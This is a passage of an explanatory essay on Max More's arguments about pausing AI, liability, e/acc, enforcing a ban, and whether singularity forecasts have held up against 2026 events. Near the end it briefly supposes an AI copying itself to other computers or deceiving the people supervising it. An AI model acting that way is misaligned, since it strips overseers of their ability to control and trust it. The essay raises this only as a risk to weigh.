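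Whether 0.2 points is a lot depends on the initial risk. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, the pause has to remove only about a fiftieth of it. If the chance is 0.4 percent, the figure from eight independent coin-flip conditions, the pause has to remove about half, which would be a very large effect for six months. If More is right about rivals and unused hardware, a pause could increase the risk. In that case *r* is negative, and the pause fails even if it delays no cures. The calculation also counts only people now alive. Anyone who also values future generations will accept a pause for a much smaller reduction in risk.

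Wood disputes the medical side of the argument. He is executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which tests combinations of anti-aging treatments on middle-aged mice, and he thinks researchers need experimental data more than better AI. The foundation's first project combined four treatments. Their effects added up but fell short of doubling the animals' remaining lifespan, which was the goal. A second project, now in its pilot phase, will use eight. Wood is raising money for this work, and success in mice might not carry over to people. But if today's AI is good enough for the research, a pause in training more powerful systems would delay a cure by much less than six months.

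More's own doubts about current AI designs, which Prisco reported, have a similar effect. The less he expects these designs to contribute to medicine, the less medical progress he should expect a pause to delay. If he doubts they will lead to superintelligence, he should also expect a pause to do less to reduce that risk.

### Liability, regulation and ruin

More wants safeguards. In a 2023 reply to Wood, he denied wanting the benefits of AI as fast as possible without safety measures. His June essay proposes holding the makers and users of AI accountable through existing liability law, including product recall, and through contracts and insurance. According to Cannon's summary of the April essay, More also supports reasonable transparency, prefers special-purpose AI to general AI, and opposes connecting powerful AI to potentially dangerous systems. The open letter also asked for liability,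 so he and its signatories agree on more than his tone suggests.

More's preference for the courts goes back to the first draft of the proactionary principle, in 2004. He wrote there that common law holds people liable for the injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. He compared the precautionary principle to a preliminary injunction, an order that stops an activity before trial, except that no court issues it. In an article for a Terasem journal, he counted pressure from socially responsible investors as a form of regulation and wrote that agencies, "if involved", should follow the proactionary principle.

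Liability gives a company a reason to prevent any harm it would have to pay for, such as harm from a defective product or bad medical advice. It works less well for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it and its insurers have, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Keeping powerful AI away from dangerous systems addresses the doom scenario more directly, but somebody would have to enforce that before any harm occurred.

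More opposes a central Department of AI. He expects regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, and he recommends the economist Gordon Tullock's work on the incentives of officials. His example of harmful regulation, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, fits excessive caution better than capture, because officials take the blame for accidents at plants they approved but not for plants that were never built. A captured agency might instead approve unsafe models from the companies it favors. Supporters of a pause have reason to fear capture, but many of them would accept an overcautious agency for superintelligence.

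Wood replied that regulation should depend on the scale of the possible failure. He agrees with More that people should make mistakes and learn from them when a failure would do only local "harm". He wants a different approach when a failure could bring global "ruin", from which a society cannot recover. If each new generation of AI carried a 1 percent chance of ruin, the chance of getting through twenty generations would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent.

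Wood's objection is better than a general appeal to caution because it accepts More's case for trial and error when an error would leave survivors. More replied that Wood's specific suggestions, such as studying ruinous scenarios and past regulation, were compatible with his own. He did not explain how anyone could learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Wood leaves open who would decide which risks are ruinous, and those people would face the incentives More describes.

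### Effective accelerationism

More's opposition to a pause has put him close to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants faster technological progress, especially in AI. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces the movement's introduction to a May 2022 tweet by the pseudonymous user Beff Jezos. More wrote an essay about e/acc for the Biostasis Technologies blog, dated October 29, 2024, and announced it in the newsletter on November 2.

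In his summary of the essay, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted, Max More judges e/acc "more right than wrong". He says it has unacknowledged roots in extropian thought and misrepresents transhumanism when it contrasts the two. He also criticizes its injunction to follow the "will of the universe". The manifesto *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* uses that phrase for a supposed thermodynamic bias toward larger and smarter civilizations that are better at extracting free energy. It also describes e/acc as "having faith" in a process of adaptation.

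More's principles are hard to reconcile with either idea, since he treats extropy as a metaphor and his practical optimism excludes faith in outside powers. He also supports measures that he told Wood would slow AI compared with doing nothing. He outlines an alternative called "long/acc", or longevity accelerationism, which measures progress by what it does for life extension. Unlike a believer in the will of the universe, he therefore has a reason to slow down if haste threatened more lives than it saved.

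### Enforcing a ban

By 2026 some advocates had moved from calling for a pause to calling for a ban. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), a contributor calls for an international ban on more powerful AI, arguing that other measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The contributor shares Wood's concern about ruin but takes it much further.

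In the January 2026 debate, More replied that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI development, and that such control would itself be an existential threat to human freedom, according to Stellar Moments' summary. Yudkowsky described a treaty under which the United States and China would bomb North Korea's data centers with conventional weapons if North Korea broke the ban. Mindplex reports that he would call this a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war.

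Sandberg thought the treaty more realistic than it sounds, since even dull bureaucratic agreements have great force in practice. He placed AI somewhere between nuclear weapons, which require control from above, and computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep in check. But he saw a difficulty that supports More. Inspectors can find the huge enrichment plants needed to make a nuclear weapon, whereas AI is becoming more efficient and needs less and less hardware.

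More's warning therefore applies much less to the six-month pause proposed in 2023 than to a permanent ban. Few companies had the large data centers needed to train a system beyond GPT-4, and governments could have monitored those data centers for six months without monitoring everyone. A ban lasting decades would have to cover smaller and smaller computers as chips and software improved. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares already propose that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight, and that limit would have to fall over time.

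## Forecasts of the pace of AI, checked against events

The value of a pause and the necessary length of a ban both depend on how fast AI advances. More expects fast progress but no sudden break in history. Instead of a singularity, he proposes a surge, a period of rapid growth that may slow and may recur. In June 2025 he began a "Singularity Series" with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", in which he argues that economic, organizational and psychological factors slow change. The second part, "The Non-Singular Singularity", followed in August.

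### Three ideas in one word

In the August post, More separates three ideas that people call the singularity. Accelerating change means technology improves at a rising rate. An intelligence explosion is AI improving AI in a runaway process. A prediction horizon is a point beyond which nobody can usefully predict the future.

Yudkowsky had earlier sorted singularity thinkers into much the same three schools. The Alignment Forum links accelerating change with Kurzweil, the intelligence explosion with the mathematician I. J. Good, and the horizon with Vinge. More had already called the singularity "really several concepts" in his obituary of Vinge, *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024). He quotes Good's 1965 argument there that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. He also quotes Vinge's comparison that a time traveler could explain the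 world of 1997 to Mark Twain in a day or two but could never explain it to a goldfish. Vinge thought the singularity would leave people in the goldfish's position.

Accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a horizon beyond which the future is unpredictable can each happen without the others. Technology accelerated through the twentieth century although no AI was improving itself. An intelligence explosion could follow decades of slow progress if one lab found a design that could improve itself. The explosion wouldn't necessarily make the future unpredictable, since a superintelligence could not travel faster than light, and several of them would probably still compete for scarce resources. A world war could make the next decade unpredictable without any AI. Max More wants change to keep accelerating, and he asks whether people can achieve that while avoiding both an explosion and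 a horizon.

Kurzweil has a simple model of acceleration, which he set out in a dialogue, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002). Computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. If *W* is the knowledge and *k* a constant, then

d*W*/d*t* = *kW*

*W* grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals and never becoming infinite. Kurzweil thinks the intervals have shortened, from three years early in the twentieth century to one year by 2002, but even that doesn't make change infinite at any point.

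Suppose that in an intelligence explosion each generation of AI designs its successor in half the time the previous step took. If the first step takes 12 months, the next ones take 6, 3 and 1.5, and an unlimited number of generations would fit into two years. Now suppose that 2 months of every step go to building hardware and running experiments, which faster thinking cannot shorten. Only the other 10 months of the first step halve each time, so the steps take 12, 7, 4.5 and 3.25 months and approach 2. Progress becomes much faster and then settles at a steady pace. The brakes More describes are delays of this kind, and much of the dispute is about how long they are and whether a superintelligence could shorten them.

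One reader doubted that there was any acceleration to slow down. US productivity grew by 110 percent from 1950 to 1985 but by only 79 percent over the next 35 years. Max More agreed that the economy showed no trend toward faster growth. He said AI might change that, but there was no sign of it so far. This supports his argument for brakes but somewhat weakens his argument for a surge.

### From the Vinge discussion to the Kurzweil dialogue

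The argument in the 2025 posts is more than 25 years old. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson describes inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, including More. Vinge replied, and in September 1998 the discussion moved to the extropians' mailing list for two weeks of open debate.

More's comment questioned two assumptions. One was that superintelligence would follow almost automatically from human-level AI. He answered that thinking faster is not the same as thinking better, and borrowed Vinge's example of a dog that thinks very fast but still can't play chess. He wrote that people already have human-level intelligence and haven't built anything smarter, and that a community of researchers can match one very fast thinker by dividing up the work. He thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades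 or even centuries.

The other assumption was that a superintelligence would transform the world within weeks. More concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," because a superintelligence would need money, partners and experiments, and so would work mostly at the pace of slower organizations. If half the time on a project goes on thinking and half on waiting for other people and for results, thinking a hundred times faster doesn't quite double its speed. He pointed out that companies had used computers for decades before they reorganized their work enough to become visibly more productive.

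Vinge hardly engaged with this. In the list message *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson complained that Vinge had only referred More to his reply to Bostrom, in which Vinge called very rapid change a "plausible side effect" of superintelligence. Hanson wanted an analysis of why changes that most people could imagine happening over a billion years should take only a few years.

By the 2002 dialogue, More was willing to call his surge a singularity, by which he meant a historically brief transition from the human condition to one without aging, in which different people might be at different stages. He expected it no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, and his best guess was around the middle of the century. He also worried about "Passive Singularitarians", his name for people who expect the singularity to save them and neglect their health while they wait. In the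 Principles, he makes the same objection to faith.

Kurzweil replied that wars and depressions had not slowed the underlying trends, and that legal and ethical obstacles were like stones in a river. But he accepted that a surge was compatible with exponential growth and expected one in the first half of the century. The two men disagreed more about how much obstacles would slow progress than about when the surge would come.

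### Yudkowsky's early reply

The more serious answer came from Yudkowsky (1998), then an enthusiast for the singularity. In *Singularity Analysis*, he called More's doubt about the step from human-level to superhuman AI the "best objection raised" in Hanson's discussion. He replied that an AI with all human abilities would be well beyond human, because it would also have a computer's speed. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with the chess computer Deep Blue, able to wonder where to put the queen and have a million moves examined a fraction of a second later. Similarly, he argued, an AI with a built-in sense for code, like the sense people have for shapes, would be a far better programmer than its makers.

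Yudkowsky expected progress to stall too, but at an earlier stage. In his account, a gain in intelligence lets the AI make its own code more efficient, which in turn makes it more intelligent. If a gain of 10 points leads to another 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total never passes 20. If each gain leads to another of 10 or more, the process keeps going. He guessed that an AI would be stuck until it understood its own architecture and would then quickly pass the human level, "a bottleneck followed by a sharp snap upwards".

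Yudkowsky also made a better case for More's view than More had. He suggested that because all humans are about equally intelligent, perhaps every mind gets stuck at that level. He countered that genes rather than human intelligence direct the brain's wiring, and that evolution stopped enlarging the brain because the extra neurons used too much energy. A limit on brains may therefore not apply to machines. He still granted that More could be right, and guessed that an AI stuck at the human level would get past it within ten years.

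Yudkowsky now considers everything he wrote up to 2002 completely obsolete. Language models did not develop as he described, because people trained them on vast amounts of data and the models did not first have to understand their own architecture. His point about combining human skills with machine speed has held up better.

### What More said about language models

In *Talking to My 1980 Self About the Future* (December 2024), More imagines telephoning himself at 16. He tells the boy that AI is as good as the best humans, or nearly so, at various tasks, but that it is "not very good at doing math" and seldom produces an original idea. He knows that others expect this to change soon, but he thinks it will take "a different approach to AI". When the boy asks whether AI will dominate or destroy humanity, More answers, "Not the current systems or any plausible extensions of them."

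He went further in the January 2026 debate. According to Stellar Moments, he said that language models were hitting scaling limits and running out of good training data, and that they had done nothing truly novel. He also doubted that they would lead to superintelligence.

| Claim | When More made it | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is weak at mathematics | December 2024 | No longer true |
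| AI has no genuinely new ideas | December 2024, January 2026 | Wrong for mathematics, still arguable elsewhere |
| Language models are hitting scaling limits | January 2026 | No slowdown has followed |
| Language models will not lead to superintelligence | 2026 | Untested |
| Current systems and plausible extensions will not dominate or destroy humanity | December 2024 | True of the systems of 2024, untested for their successors |
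| Institutions and habits slow the effects of AI | 1998 to 2026 | Holds so far |

### Mathematics and new ideas

More was describing the AI of 2024, and his description of its mathematical ability was out of date within two years. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reports that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that month, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In 1998 More had relied on human researchers' ability to divide up a task. AI agents can do this too, and a company can put thousands of them on one problem overnight.

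It is harder to say whether the ideas were new. According to the same article, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October, is better evidence of originality. The conjecture implies that even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is infeasible for many optimization problems. In "The Mathocalypse", Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the AI's proof contains a completely new construction.

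"Quantifying the mathocalypse", a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The AI results therefore did not come mostly from searching for counterexamples, which may take less imagination than other kinds of proof.

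More could reply that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check a proof. According to the LessWrong discussion *Beliefs and position mid 2026*, language models trained on automatically graded tasks can match or exceed world-class human performance with a reasonable amount of data. Essays and business strategies are much harder to grade. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. So More's doubt about new ideas may still hold where nobody can check the answer. His belief that mathematics would need a different approach has held up less well, unless he counts this training as one, though it builds on language models rather than replacing them.

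### AI in AI research

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated in "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026) that models at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This was the opposite of the slowdown expected in 2026 from a shortage of training data and diminishing returns from scale. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the estimate.

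The finding counts against More's 1998 argument that AIs would do no better than human scientists at raising the level of intelligence. If METR's estimate is right, people and AI at one company now improve models together much faster than they did a year or two earlier. The estimate does not establish an intelligence explosion, in which the pace would have to keep doubling. METR's comparison covers only one doubling, and progress that doubles its pace once and then holds steady is a surge. More's forecast of a surge therefore still stands, but one of his main reasons for it looks weaker.

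We don't yet know whether language models will themselves become superintelligent, but the answer may matter less than More supposes. According to *Beliefs and position mid 2026*, a model that worked a hundred times faster than people could do theoretical research at that speed wherever it didn't have to wait for experiments, and could use the results to make AI smarter. Mindplex reports a similar view from the January debate, that language models are tools for building whatever comes next. If so, superintelligence could still arrive soon even if More is right about the limits of today's designs.

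His claim about domination and destruction is the hardest to test. It was true of the systems of December 2024, but he did not say what counts as a plausible extension of them. If a dangerous system appeared, he could say it was not one. In the imaginary telephone call he gives no reasons, beyond telling his younger self that it's complicated.

### Jobs, habits and the S-curve

The record so far best supports More's case for brakes. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled ("November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs", HRD America, December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a country with well over 150 million workers ("Goldman crunches the layoff math", Fortune, December 2026). Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied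 to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend.

AI has affected some occupations more. "After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking" (Revelio Labs, October 2026) puts call center employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The fall is gradual, even though chatbots can plainly do this work. This contrasts sharply with mathematics, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan explain the contrast much as More would. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organizations will determine the pace of its effects.

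None of this shows that the constraints on AI's pace will last. Businesses took decades to get much out of computers, so either slow or sudden change could follow these four years of employment figures. People have also taken up AI faster than More's argument suggests. He told his younger self that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users in 2024. OpenAI's "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all.

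According to Prisco, More thinks adoption often follows an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat, because regulation and culture hold it back. The early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth, so it is too early to tell from the rise in users which curve adoption is following.

A slow effect on the economy doesn't make superintelligence safe, either. The blog post *AI #161 Part 2* calls it a common error to list some bottlenecks and conclude that superintelligent AI would not be very different from today's. Max More avoids this error, since he expects a surge to transform human life. But the obstacles he describes would mainly slow what AI does through companies and markets. An AI that copied itself to other computers or deceived the people supervising it would not have to wait for businesses to reorganize.

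### More and Prisco change places

When Prisco and More met on the extropians' list in the late 1990s, Prisco enjoyed the list's optimism but thought its timelines were unrealistic. Recent progress in AI has made him far more hopeful about all the technologies the extropians wanted. More, by contrast, has become more cautious about the short term, although in their conversation he acknowledged that AI has helped with mathematical proofs and that self-driving taxis have arrived.

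More may be cautious partly because he saw an earlier surge fade. He recalls that the singularity felt near in the second half of the 1990s, when the stock market was booming, the web was growing and the human genome was being decoded. Then internet stocks crashed and approvals of new drugs declined. At the end of 2024 he was hopeful that the 2020s might turn out like the 1990s.

So far, Prisco's optimism has proved more accurate than More's caution about mathematics, but less accurate about aging. In 2002 More thought it fairly likely that people would achieve extremely long lives before superintelligence. In 2024 he told his younger self that there had been "basically zero progress" in extending the maximum lifespan. He now recommends biostasis, his preferred word for cryonics, as a "Plan A", because breakthroughs in life extension may not come in time for his generation.
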